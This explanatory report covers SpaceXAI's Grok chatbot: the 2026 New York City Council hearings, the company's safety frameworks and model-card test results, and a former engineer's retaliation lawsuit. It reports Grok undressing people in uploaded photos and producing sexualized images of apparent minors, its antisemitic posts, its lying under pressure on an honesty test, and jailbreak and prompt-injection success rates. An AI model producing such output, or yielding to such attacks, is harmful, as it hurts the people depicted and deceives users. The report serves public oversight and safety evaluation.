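# SpaceXAI's testimony on Grok's safety and the New York City Council's rejection of it

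## SpaceXAI, Grok and the New York City Council

On 16 October 2026 a manager from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence business, testified under oath to the New York City Council about the safety of the company's chatbot, Grok. The manager, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, appeared by video link before the Council's Committee on Technology. SpaceXAI had missed a hearing on 5 October despite a subpoena, a binding order to testify, and the Council had then threatened to take the company to court. Afterwards Julie Menin, the Council's Speaker, or elected leader, called Castillo Madrid's testimony unsatisfactory, unacceptable and not credible.

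The most quoted account of that verdict comes from the Spanish news agency EFE, whose full dispatch appears in Calibre800's *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX SOBRE LOS RIESGOS* (2026). The same sentence opens ABC Color's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos* (2026), from Paraguay, and Periódico Zócalo's *Nueva York reprueba respuestas de SpaceX sobre seguridad de su IA*, from Mexico, so the three are effectively one account. EFE translated Menin's remarks into Spanish, and some of the adjectives now attributed to her are translations back into English. An English source, BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*, quotes her calling the testimony "simply unacceptable". The witness's rank also changed in translation. EFE called her a director, while Norman-Diamond and Cirrone (2026), in *New York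 City Council to question SpaceX official over AI safety*, gave her title as senior manager of global government affairs.

### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Musk founded the company as xAI with 11 researchers in March 2023 and announced it that July. He said a politically correct AI would be dangerous and promised one that would be "maximally truth-seeking". The company released the first version of Grok in November 2023.

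xAI then went through two mergers with other Musk companies. It acquired the owner of the social network X effective 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an investor filing dated 1 June. The filing treats both as deals between entities under common control. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put xAI's share of the combined value at $250 billion. In May Musk said that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, and in July the business took the name SpaceXAI.

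Between those two announcements, on 12 June 2026, SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time, in the largest stock market listing to date. The offering valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, and the shares trade on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol SPCX. The shares sold to the public carry one vote each, while a second class carries ten, and SpaceX told investors in the filing that Musk would be able to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. The AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

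On 4 October, just before the hearing, Musk agreed in a reply to a user on X to rename the unit again, this time to SpaceXSI. *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), a Reuters story in Daily Maverick, linked the change to President Trump's push to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By 13 October the company's website carried the new name. Menin and the local press kept using SpaceXAI, and EFE mostly used SpaceX, to refer to the same business.

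### Grok and its place inside X

Grok is both a chatbot and the family of AI models behind it. It answers questions in text, and since August 2024 it has also made images from written descriptions. In March 2025 xAI let users edit photos by uploading a picture and typing the change they want. Grok also makes video. Grok 4.7, the version current at the time of the hearing, dates from 21 September 2026.

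Photo editing is the feature that matters most for the dispute in New York. The steps are the same whoever is in the photo, and that person may not know about it. A user who uploads a stranger's holiday photo and asks to have the clothes removed is requesting a non-consensual sexualized image, which is a sexual or undressed picture of a real person made without that person's agreement. The company's safeguards determine whether the user gets one.

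People can use Grok through its own website and phone apps, in Tesla cars, and inside X. On the website or in the app, an image stays between the user and the software until the user shares it. On X, however, a user can address Grok in a reply to someone else's post, and Grok's answer appears in the same thread, where any reader can see and repost it. Making the image also publishes it, so the user has no time to reconsider and a moderator has no time to catch it first. If the original post is a woman's photograph of herself, the altered version can appear directly below it, where her own followers can see it.

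Grok's output could reach a large audience. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026), a blog's summary of the listing documents, reports that SpaceX's AI segment had about 550 million monthly active users at the end of March 2026, who wrote 350 million posts a day. The segment includes X, so the figure measures how many people might see Grok's output and gives little indication of how many use Grok. SpaceXAI runs both the software that makes an image and the network that spreads it, so one company is responsible for both parts of the problem.

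### How a company limits what a chatbot produces

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from producing harmful output. Companies use several together because they fail in different ways.

Refusal training changes the model itself. A language model first learns from an enormous body of text to continue almost any passage plausibly, including passages nobody would want it to continue. The company then trains it further on sample requests paired with the answers the company wants, and rewards it for declining dangerous requests. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse such requests, but not a strict rule, so a user who rewords a request or presents it as fiction can sometimes get an answer that the plain version would not have produced.

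Engineers can also give the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the software places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The prompt might set the tone or list things the model must not do. Staff can rewrite it in minutes, while retraining the model takes far longer. But a careless edit takes effect just as quickly, and the model may follow an instruction in most conversations and miss it in others. SpaceXAI has a public repository of Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can read at least these instructions.

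Filters are programs separate from the main model, often smaller models trained only to classify material. They score a request before the main model receives it and the result before the user sees it, and they block the exchange if a score exceeds a threshold the company chooses. Checking results is especially important for pictures, because innocuous words can produce an indecent image.

In moderation, software or staff find harmful content that earlier safeguards missed, after a user has requested or posted it. They remove it and may block the user's account. By then, someone may have seen the image or saved a copy.

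Testing before release lets the company find gaps in the safeguards before others do. Its staff or hired outsiders try every trick they can think of to extract harmful output, and they run fixed sets of requests to count how often the safeguards fail. Testing protects people only if the company is willing to act on bad results. At the 5 October hearing, Calibre800 reported, Menin demanded that AI companies commit under oath to holding back models that fail safety evaluations.

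A woman who uploads a photo of her adult brother in a gray coat and asks an image-editing chatbot to make the coat red is making a harmless request.

Well before the woman typed anything, testers should have tried hundreds of clothing edits, decent and indecent, and fixed what went wrong. Now a filter scores her words, which raise no concern, and her photo, which shows a real person and may call for stricter handling later. The software adds the system prompt, which might allow edits to pictures of real people but forbid undressing them. The model has trained on many ordinary edits like this one, so it produces the picture. A second filter checks the picture for nudity and finds none, so the woman receives the picture with the red coat. If she posts it and her brother objects, he can report it, and a moderator decides whether it stays up.

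Suppose she had asked for the coat to be removed instead. With a sweater underneath, this is as innocent as the first request, but the same words could begin a series of edits that ends with the brother undressed. A filter that checks each request separately may allow every step. The safeguards have to consider the photo, the earlier edits and the finished picture together, which is much harder than matching forbidden words.

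Strict filters have a drawback too, because they refuse more harmless requests. If a service receives a million image requests a day, one in a thousand of them abusive, a filter that is right 99 percent of the time on both kinds will stop 990 of the 1,000 abusive requests and let 10 through. It will also refuse 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, about ten for every abusive request it stops. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the remaining 10 but refuse more harmless requests. These figures are invented, but any company that runs such a filter faces this tradeoff, and choosing the threshold is as much a business decision as a technical one.

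### What the Council can and cannot do

The New York City Council is the city's legislature, with 51 members, each elected by a district. A bill gets a number and the label "Intro.", short for Introduction. If the Council passes it, the mayor can sign or veto it, and two thirds of the members can override a veto.

The New York City Council's *Press Releases* from autumn 2026 report that the Council passed Romanch's Law, which will end horse-drawn carriages in Central Park by June 2028, and scheduled a vote on Intro. 891-A, Menin's bill to stop businesses from using personal data to set individual prices. They also cover a lawsuit in which Mayor Mamdani's administration is fighting a law the Council had passed, Local Law 129 of 2026, on payments to school paraprofessionals.

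The Council had already legislated on the city's own use of AI. In November 2025 it passed the GUARD Act, a package of bills built around a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability. One of them, Menin's Intro. 926, sets citywide standards for fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation (New York City Council, 2025). Another requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before deployment. According to the Council's description of the amended bill, the standards in Intro. 926 apply to city agencies when they develop or buy AI. They don't cover a New Yorker's use of Grok on her own phone.

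The Council also holds oversight hearings, public sessions at which a committee questions witnesses to inform legislation. These witnesses often come from outside city government. Menin, for example, called on the presidents of ten colleges and universities to testify under oath in December 2026 about protecting students from sexual misconduct. A witness under oath who knowingly lies about something material risks prosecution for perjury, a risk a company doesn't run by issuing a vague press release. The oath does much less to make a witness informative, since "I don't know" is a lawful answer if it is true.

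Most companies appear before the Council when asked. Four of SpaceXAI's competitors, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to appear under oath on 5 October (Stan, 2026, *'These firms owe it to the public'*). But the Council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, the first subpoena of Menin's speakership (Tissera, 2026, *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*).

At the 16 October hearing, the Council could put SpaceXAI's sworn answers on the public record and use them in drafting bills. The Council does not license AI models, so SpaceXAI needed no permission from the city to release Grok, and the Council could not order the company to withdraw it. Courts, rather than oversight hearings, decide whether anyone broke the law or owes damages. City law must also give way where it conflicts with state or federal law, which limits how the Council could regulate a product offered nationwide.

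Menin came to the hearing with experience as a regulator. A lawyer, she had been the city's commissioner of consumer affairs, its commissioner of media and entertainment, and its director for the 2020 census before her election to the Council. She has represented District 5, which covers parts of the Upper East Side and all of Roosevelt Island, since January 2022. She chaired the committee on consumer and worker protection until her colleagues elected her Speaker on 7 January 2026 (New York City Council, 2026).

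Carmen De La Rosa chairs the Committee on Technology, which held the hearing. She represents Marble Hill, at the northern edge of Manhattan, as The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026) noted. The Speaker, who leads the whole Council, took a prominent part in the questioning. De La Rosa told the hearing that the Council would keep pursuing legislation on the subject.

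## Grok's safeguards and their record before the hearing

By October 2026, SpaceXAI had published three types of document about Grok's safety. A safety framework sets out which dangers the company looks for and when it would hold a model back. A model card gives the test results for one model. An acceptable use policy lists what customers may not do with any Grok model. On xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, the company says it publishes the cards and the framework to keep the community informed. SpaceXAI wrote all these documents and ran most of the tests they report.

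### The safety framework

xAI (2025) released a first draft of a *Risk Management Framework* in February 2025. The draft applied to future models that the company had not yet begun to develop, and xAI planned to update it within three months. It took six. The version that xAI (2025) issued on 20 August covers malicious use, meaning people who use a model to do harm, and loss of control, meaning a model that its operators can no longer direct or stop.

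xAI released Grok 4 in between. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted on 17 July that the model had come out without a system card, the report that other leading laboratories publish alongside a new model. xAI's card for Grok 4 also dates from 20 August, more than a month later.

Under the August framework, xAI would release a model only if it lied on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, a public test of honesty. The test puts a model in a situation that rewards lying, asks it the same thing without the pressure, and counts how often the two answers conflict. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, which had lied on 71.9 percent of the questions. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the web forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns"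 because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. That may be a fair view of a coding tool, but xAI still released a model that exceeded the framework's limit by more than 20 points.

In the next version, last updated on 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) renamed the document the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* and stated that it complied with a new California law on the most advanced models. The law addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

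The December framework named four public tests of what a model could do for an attacker. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems from dozens of expert virologists. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy is a multiple-choice exam on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. BioLP-bench requires the model to find a mistake planted in a laboratory protocol, and Cybench contains 40 professional-level hacking challenges. xAI also worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, to build a private set of harmless and restricted biology and chemistry questions that measures how a model responds to requests for dangerous help. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. The limit on dishonesty stayed at 1 in 2, and xAI planned to add more limits.

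Six months later it dropped both. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026, still in force during the October hearings, contains no numerical threshold. It covers four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, meaning large-scale misuse of persuasive models. Some of the vocabulary comes from the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The company commits to a full assessment of its models at least once a year, and to releasing a model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable after reviewing "risk tiers" and adding a safety margin. It does not state where the tiers begin or how wide the margin is.

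The change has some justification, because one percentage from one set of questions is a crude basis for releasing a model, and xAI now also considers attacks by human experts and how reliable the tests are. But people outside the company can no longer compare a published score with its limits.

The company makes the final judgment itself. In December it had credited SecureBio, the US standards agency NIST and the research organization RAND, among others, with helping to identify the steps in making a weapon at which Grok's filters should intervene, and had cited independent assessments of its models' hacking ability. The June version names no outside reviewer. It also does not cover sexualized images, although xAI reserved the option to assess risks beyond the four areas.

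### One answer in twenty

Suppose testers asked a model 1,000 restricted biology and chemistry questions. Under the December rule, xAI could deploy the model if it answered 49 of them but not if it answered 50, because the rate had to be below 1 in 20.

A person who really wants the information will keep trying after a refusal. If every attempt had an independent 4.9 percent chance of success, a person who tried 20 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.951^20). Real attempts are not independent. A model that has refused a question will probably refuse it again if the wording is the same, while a new wording may have a far better chance than average. The limit applies to an average over questions, so it doesn't limit what one determined person can obtain.

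The rate also doesn't measure how much harm an answer could do. Forty-nine vague replies with facts from a textbook would produce the same score as 49 complete protocols. The result depends on which questions the testers chose, and xAI had good reason to keep those private. All of the questions were about biology and chemistry, so a model could get a perfect score and still digitally undress anyone whose photo a user uploaded.

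### The model cards

xAI's way of testing refusals changed little between models. The company keeps an internal set of requests that break its safety policy, several thousand of them in six languages by 2026. It puts each one to the new model, and a separate model judges whether the new one helped or refused. Testers then repeat the exercise with jailbreaks, which are wordings that try to talk a model out of its safeguards. They also test the model as an agent, meaning that it carries out a task with software tools instead of just answering.

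| Model and date of card | Forbidden requests answered | With jailbreaks | Malicious agent tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 5–7% | 0–2% | 4–14% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 0% | 0–2% | 30% |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 0.93% | 0.04–3.9% | Not given |

The first row of the table shows ranges because xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) covers two modes of the model, one of which reasons at length before answering. At the time, xAI also had input filters for several kinds of request, including requests for child sexual abuse material.

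xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is the most relevant card for the public because the company released that model in its consumer apps. In chat, the compliance rate on the same set of forbidden requests fell from between 5 and 7 percent to zero after rounding. As an agent, however, Grok 4.20 complied with 30 percent of explicitly malicious tasks, such as fraud and harassment. In another test, attacks that hid instructions in the material the model was working on succeeded 33 percent of the time.

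In an automated audit, the new model's violation rate in agent tasks rose from 18 to 32 percent when testers added a system prompt that encouraged misuse. The older Grok 4's rate was 16 percent with or without such a prompt. xAI attributed the increase to the new model being better at following system prompts, including harmful ones.

Grok 4.20 produces only text, but on the Grok website and on X it can call a separate tool, Grok Imagine, to make pictures. The card contains no test of whether those pictures are safe, although xAI published it in April 2026, three months after the worst episode in Grok's history, which involved unsafe pictures. Outside evaluators, whom xAI did not name, tested an early version of the model and focused mainly on catastrophic risks. The card also omits a result for the 1-in-20 limit, which was still in force. xAI wrote only that its filter refused "almost all"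 direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has many more safety results than the earlier cards, but it covers a model that was then offered to developers and office users, with release on the consumer apps and X to follow. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* had included the same caveat. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.93 percent of harmful requests. Some of these requests were well disguised, so the figure is not directly comparable with the zero for Grok 4.20. Compliance under the company's standard set of jailbreak attacks fell from 0.73 percent for Grok 4.5 to 0.04 percent for Grok 4.6, but it rose from 1.5 to 3.9 percent on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test.

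The card gives a compliance rate of 0.00 percent for child safety but omits the size of the test, which determines how much weight the result deserves. If there were 1,000 prompts and no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, since a model with that rate would pass such a test without a failure about one time in twenty. The test also covers only text, because Grok 4.6 produces only text.

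SpaceXAI wrote in the same card that Grok 4.6 scored below the safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, which it said were defined in the June framework. That framework gives no figures, so readers can't compare the model's published score with the thresholds.

Outside companies have tested a few of these safeguards. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests, ran the questions on radiological and nuclear weapons and found that Grok 4.6 handled 97.9 percent correctly. The model refused every dangerous request in SpaceXAI's own biology and chemistry tests, but it did much worse in a test of agent tasks by the biology firm LatchBio, where it refused 59.2 percent of the tasks written to look like an attacker's and completed 64.8 percent of the routine ones. xAI published these figures on its news page and pointed out that no other model in the comparison had scored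 above 50 percent on both. This is a real achievement, since a model can easily do well on one by doing badly on the other, but Grok still did not refuse about two in five of the dangerous tasks.

Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that the company announced new safeguards with Grok 4.7 and record scores on LatchBio's test and HackerBench. HackerBench is SpaceXAI's own test of hacking requests.

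### The acceptable use policy

xAI's policy for customers, which took effect on 2 January 2025, prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualization or exploitation of children (xAI, 2025). It did not explicitly prohibit editing a photo to undress someone. A user who edited a stranger's photo to show them in a bikini could argue that the result was not pornography, although it might still have violated the policy's general rule on privacy.

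The version of 14 August 2026, which by late October appeared under the name SpaceXSI (2026), closes that gap by forbidding "undressing or nudifying real persons" and any other alteration that shows a real person in an intimate or sexual context. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026), a record from a service that monitors companies' terms, contains the same wording from a copy of 12 July, so the company added the clause between January 2025 and July 2026.

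The policy has no test or numerical limit, and only the company enforces it. Users who break the rules can lose their accounts, and the company reports suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. People who find altered pictures of themselves can report them through a menu in Grok or by email. These steps all come after Grok has made the picture. The policy makes the customer responsible for following the rules and does not determine whether the software will carry out a forbidden request.

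### The posts of July 2025

Grok's first major public failure came in July 2025, when it posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Edser reports in *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* that Musk said Grok had been too eager to please and that users had manipulated it. Earlier, Grok had repeatedly brought up South African racial politics, which the company blamed on an "unauthorised modification" that directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. If both explanations are right, users manipulated Grok into making the July remarks, but the earlier failure happened because someone was able to change its instructions without permission, which better refusal training would not have prevented.

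### The sexualized images of December 2025 and January 2026

In late December 2025, growing numbers of X users began asking Grok to alter pictures that people had posted of themselves, using the photo editing feature that xAI had introduced that March. This kind of image model keeps most of the photo and generates the changed part from patterns learned from other pictures. If it removes a person's clothes, it generates a body that fits the face, pose and light. Viewers may take the result for a photograph, though it doesn't show the person's real body. Grok then posted the results publicly on X.

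Musk encouraged the trend. He promoted the feature by posting a picture of himself in a bikini, according to Belanger (2026) in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*.

On 2 January, Bloomberg's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok had made and published pictures of minors in minimal clothing, in apparent violation of xAI's own policy. The images later came down. xAI did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

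The first official reply came on 3 January from X Safety, the account X uses to announce enforcement. It said that X removes illegal content and acts against the accounts responsible, and warned that users who prompted Grok to make such material could face suspension and legal consequences. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) criticized the reply for including no apology and no change to Grok. The company had treated the problem as a matter of moderating individual accounts, while Grok kept accepting requests.

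Days earlier, in its 30 December framework, xAI had described Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage because people could see and criticize its answers there, and the company could monitor them and respond rapidly. Public visibility did bring the images to light quickly, but it was also how they spread.

#### How many images

The researcher Genevieve Oh analyzed the images that the Grok account posted to X over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or nudifying, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That rate amounts to about 160,000 a day. The count excludes images people made privately in the Grok app or on its website, and it covers a single day near the height of the trend.

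The estimate of about 23,000 sexualized images of children comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group that studies social media. It covers 11 days in which Grok's account posted about 4.6 million images on X. The group took a random sample of 20,000 of these images and sorted them with software, and staff checked those that seemed to show sexualized children. The group then scaled the results up to all 4.6 million images. It estimated that roughly 3 million were sexualized images of people of any age, including children.

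The figure for children, 23,000 out of 4.6 million, is 0.5 percent, so it rests on about 100 pictures in the sample. With a count that small, chance alone could move the estimate to anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The estimate of 23,000 is still very large, at about 2,100 images a day.

The group's counting criteria matter more than the sampling error. Its definition of "sexualized" included realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses, so a court would not class all 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material. The researchers also judged age by appearance. They looked at the finished pictures and not the requests behind them, so the estimate does not separate altered photos of real children from pictures of invented ones. The estimate is good evidence that Grok produced tens of thousands of sexualized pictures of apparent children, but much weaker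 evidence of how many children were victims.

Futurism (2026) cites a finding by Decoherence Media that people were using Grok to depict women in swastika bikinis, often with their arms raised in a Roman salute. One of the women was a Holocaust survivor.

#### What the company restricted

xAI's first restriction, in the second week of January, limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make such pictures there and gave the company payment details for the rest. It did not stop a subscriber from undressing someone. Futurism pointed out as well that, according to Wired, Grok's website was still producing extremely graphic sexual images for free, including some of apparent children.

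The second restriction came on Wednesday, 14 January, when the company wrote on X that it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The change applied to subscribers too, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). It restricted the software itself, about a week and a half after X Safety had put the responsibility on users. The announcement referred to the Grok account on X but did not mention Grok's app or website.

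X declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 15 January. Musk, however, had written of the critics that "they just want to suppress free speech", and he reposted messages attacking the British government, including one with AI-generated pictures of Prime Minister Keir Starmer in a bikini, according to The Verge (2026).

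### Tests after the restrictions

Journalists tested the new safeguards almost immediately. Peters (2026), in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*, reported that it was still easy to get Grok to edit photographs of real people into sexualized poses. Such a test proves that the safeguards had gaps, but it cannot measure how often they failed. The number of abusive images may well still have fallen sharply.

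On 22 January, Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, published a broader review. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) examined Grok in the mobile app, on the website and through its account on X, and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" because of serious safety failures, poor age verification and failing content moderation. Grok's Kids Mode also failed in the organization's tests. The app was rated 13 and over in Apple's store and "Teen" in Google's, so its makers had to plan for teenage users.

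Months later, Wired looked through hundreds of public links on Grok's website and still found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of women who had not consented, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some had appeared on X only days before. Grok keeps creations private by default, so Wired could see only what users had chosen to share, and its count can't be used to estimate how common such content is among the rest. But the findings show that the January measures had not covered everything Grok could make.

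According to Edser, SpaceX disclosed Grok's "spicy" mode, a setting with looser limits on what it produces, as a business risk in its listing documents.

### What governments did

Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok, doing so temporarily over the weekend of 10 and 11 January, with both citing pornographic material. SiliconANGLE reported that India, France, Canada and the European Union had called for action against X. California opened an investigation. That week, the US Defense Department announced that it would begin using Grok in military systems.

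Ofcom, Britain's regulator for online platforms, opened an inquiry on 12 January into whether X had broken existing law. The Home Office announced that it would outlaw nudification tools, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a survey of government reactions. X later revised its terms for British users. Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* reports that the new terms explain at greater length how automated systems protect children and add sections on reporting breaches of the Online Safety Act. The archive believes the revised description of X's technology did not significantly affect the system itself.

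The European Commission extended an order requiring X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026, so that officials could assess whether the company had complied with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms. In the United States, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, saying it violated the stores' terms. Belanger reported that the stores had refused for days to cut off access.

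These January measures were blocks, inquiries and demands. An inquiry shows that a regulator saw a serious question, and a preservation order keeps evidence available, but neither is a finding that X or xAI had broken the law.

### Jess Asato

Individuals have had to pursue the company on their own. Belanger reported in January that asking Grok to delete a fake nude may force a victim to bring any lawsuit in the court that Musk's company has chosen.

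Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament who is in a legal dispute with SpaceXAI, also testified to the New York City Council. EFE reports that she spoke at the 5 October hearing, which SpaceXAI missed, and not at the one on 16 October. Her testimony gives only one side of the dispute.

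## Devin Kim's dismissal, lawsuit and testimony

Like Asato, Devin Kim testified to the Council while in a legal dispute with the company, but Kim had helped build Grok. Kim, a whistleblower, worked at xAI as an engineer until September 2025 and says the company fired him for raising safety concerns. Since June 2026 he has been president of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. He and Castillo Madrid both testified at the 16 October hearing.

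### Kim's career

Kim joined xAI in 2024, the year after Musk founded it. He had previously been an engineer at Scale AI, working on content understanding and on trust and safety systems, according to CAIS (2026). *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety*, a TechCrunch article by Bellan (2026), reports that one of his projects there produced training data for systems that detect harmful content.

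Kim was one of the first members of xAI's post-training team. Post-training turns a model that can only continue a text into a usable chatbot, and it includes refusal training. Kim eventually led research tooling, the software that xAI's researchers used to develop Grok. According to the lawsuit, xAI promoted him to a key leadership position within months of hiring him. An engineer in that position would probably know which colleagues worked on refusals, but both Kim and CAIS describe his own job as work on tools and infrastructure.

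On 3 October 2025 Kim wrote on X that September had been his last month at xAI. He wrote proudly of the work, saying his team had built "some of the world's best systems to accelerate Grok's development". On 2 June 2026 the Center for AI Safety announced his appointment to the new post of president. He leads its research, strategy, and dealings with policymakers and national security officials. The nonprofit had once been on good terms with xAI, which named the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as an adviser when the company launched in July 2023.

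### The lawsuit

Kim sued xAI and SpaceX on 9 June 2026, a week after the announcement and three days before SpaceX first sold shares to the public. His suit, filed in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California, accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge. He is seeking a declaration that the companies broke the law, along with unspecified compensatory and punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story. SpaceX bought xAI more than four months after Kim lost his job.

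According to the complaint, Kim repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was not prioritizing safety in developing Grok. He worried that Grok could incite discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. After the "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025, he worked on re-evaluating the model's political bias and discriminatory tendencies. He planned to present his findings to company leadership in the week of 15 September. Before he could, his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, called him into a meeting and said they should "go [their] separate ways". Kim says Ba gave no satisfactory reason.

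The timing of the dismissal is the most suggestive part of Kim's account. A manager who wanted to keep a critical presentation from the leadership would have had a motive to act that week. But a manager who had decided in August to dismiss Kim for some other reason might have chosen the same week, and Kim would have experienced it the same way. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing when Ba made the decision, whether he knew about the presentation, and what he had written about Kim's work before then. Emails, calendars and the slides could answer much of this, and each side in a California lawsuit can demand such records from the other before trial.

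The main statute in the case is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, according to an employment law firm's blog post, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. It protects employees who tell a government agency or a superior about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. If he does, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons.

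Under this statute, a report has to concern a breach of law, so a general worry that a product is dangerous is not enough. This explains why the complaint alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts" and connects Kim's concerns to internet regulation, consumer protection, unfair business practices, and arms and explosives rules. A verdict would not necessarily show whether Grok was safe. Kim could win without proving that the model was unsafe, provided that he reasonably believed he was reporting a breach of law and his reports contributed to his dismissal. He could also lose even if the model was unsafe, if the company proved that it had another reason to dismiss him.

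xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters and TechCrunch asked for comment in June, and Bellan also approached Ba. The published account of the dismissal is therefore Kim's own, as his lawyers chose to present it. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) gives the same sequence of complaints, planned presentation and firing, but it takes that sequence from the lawsuit and does not confirm it independently.

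### Ba and Musk

The complaint puts nearly all the blame on Ba, who left xAI in 2026. It portrays him as vehemently opposed to safety measures and determined to make xAI the first company to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Ba allegedly told Kim that "AI will kill us all anyway" and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly.

The lawsuit portrays Musk much more favorably than Ba. Kim's lawyers write that Musk directed xAI to follow the law and put proper safety testing in place, and that Ba ignored him. This is surprising in a lawsuit against two of Musk's companies, and it makes the case harder to dismiss as an attack on him. It also helps Kim, because if Musk had asked for safety testing, Kim was pressing for what the head of the company wanted and Ba was defying instructions. The distinction between Musk and Ba does little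 to help the companies, since an employer is generally responsible for a supervisor's decision to fire someone.

In its one specific example, the complaint alleges that around August 2025 Ba tried to help xAI avoid testing required under European safety rules by misrepresenting aspects of "Grok Code 1" during its release, and that Musk ultimately had to intervene. The EU's obligations for general-purpose AI models had begun to apply on 2 August. The most demanding of them, including safety evaluations, cover only models that the law classes as posing a systemic risk. If those are the rules in question, a company's description of a model could affect how much testing it had to do.

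Some of Kim's account fits the public record. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 that month, although the model far exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. This confirms that xAI applied its standard loosely in the month Kim complains about, but it does not show that anyone misled a regulator or that Musk intervened. If Musk intervened in writing, his messages would be among the best evidence in the case.

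Kim's favorable account of Musk also covers events only up to September 2025. The following winter, Musk promoted Grok's photo editing while users were using it to undress strangers in photos. Musk may have insisted on testing for weapons risks in 2025 and cared much less about sexualized pictures a few months later, so both accounts can be true.

### What Kim told the Council

Kim repeated the core of his complaint at the hearing, four months after he filed it. The fullest account of his testimony is *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026), an article in The Korea Daily that draws on the local broadcaster PIX11. Kim testified that he had built systems used for Grok's training and development and had raised concerns that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He said his boss had told him that ensuring AI safety was useless and that AI would kill everyone anyway.

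The Korea Daily published the story in Korean and English, and links to the Korean text as the original. Kim's words may therefore have been translated from English into Korean and back, and "useless" may not be the word he used. The remark about AI killing everyone is more reliable, because it matches the quotation in the complaint. Kim has been consistent about it since June, which gives it some support, but the account still comes only from him. Confirmation would have to come from Ba, from someone else who heard the remark, or from a message in which one of them mentioned it at the time.

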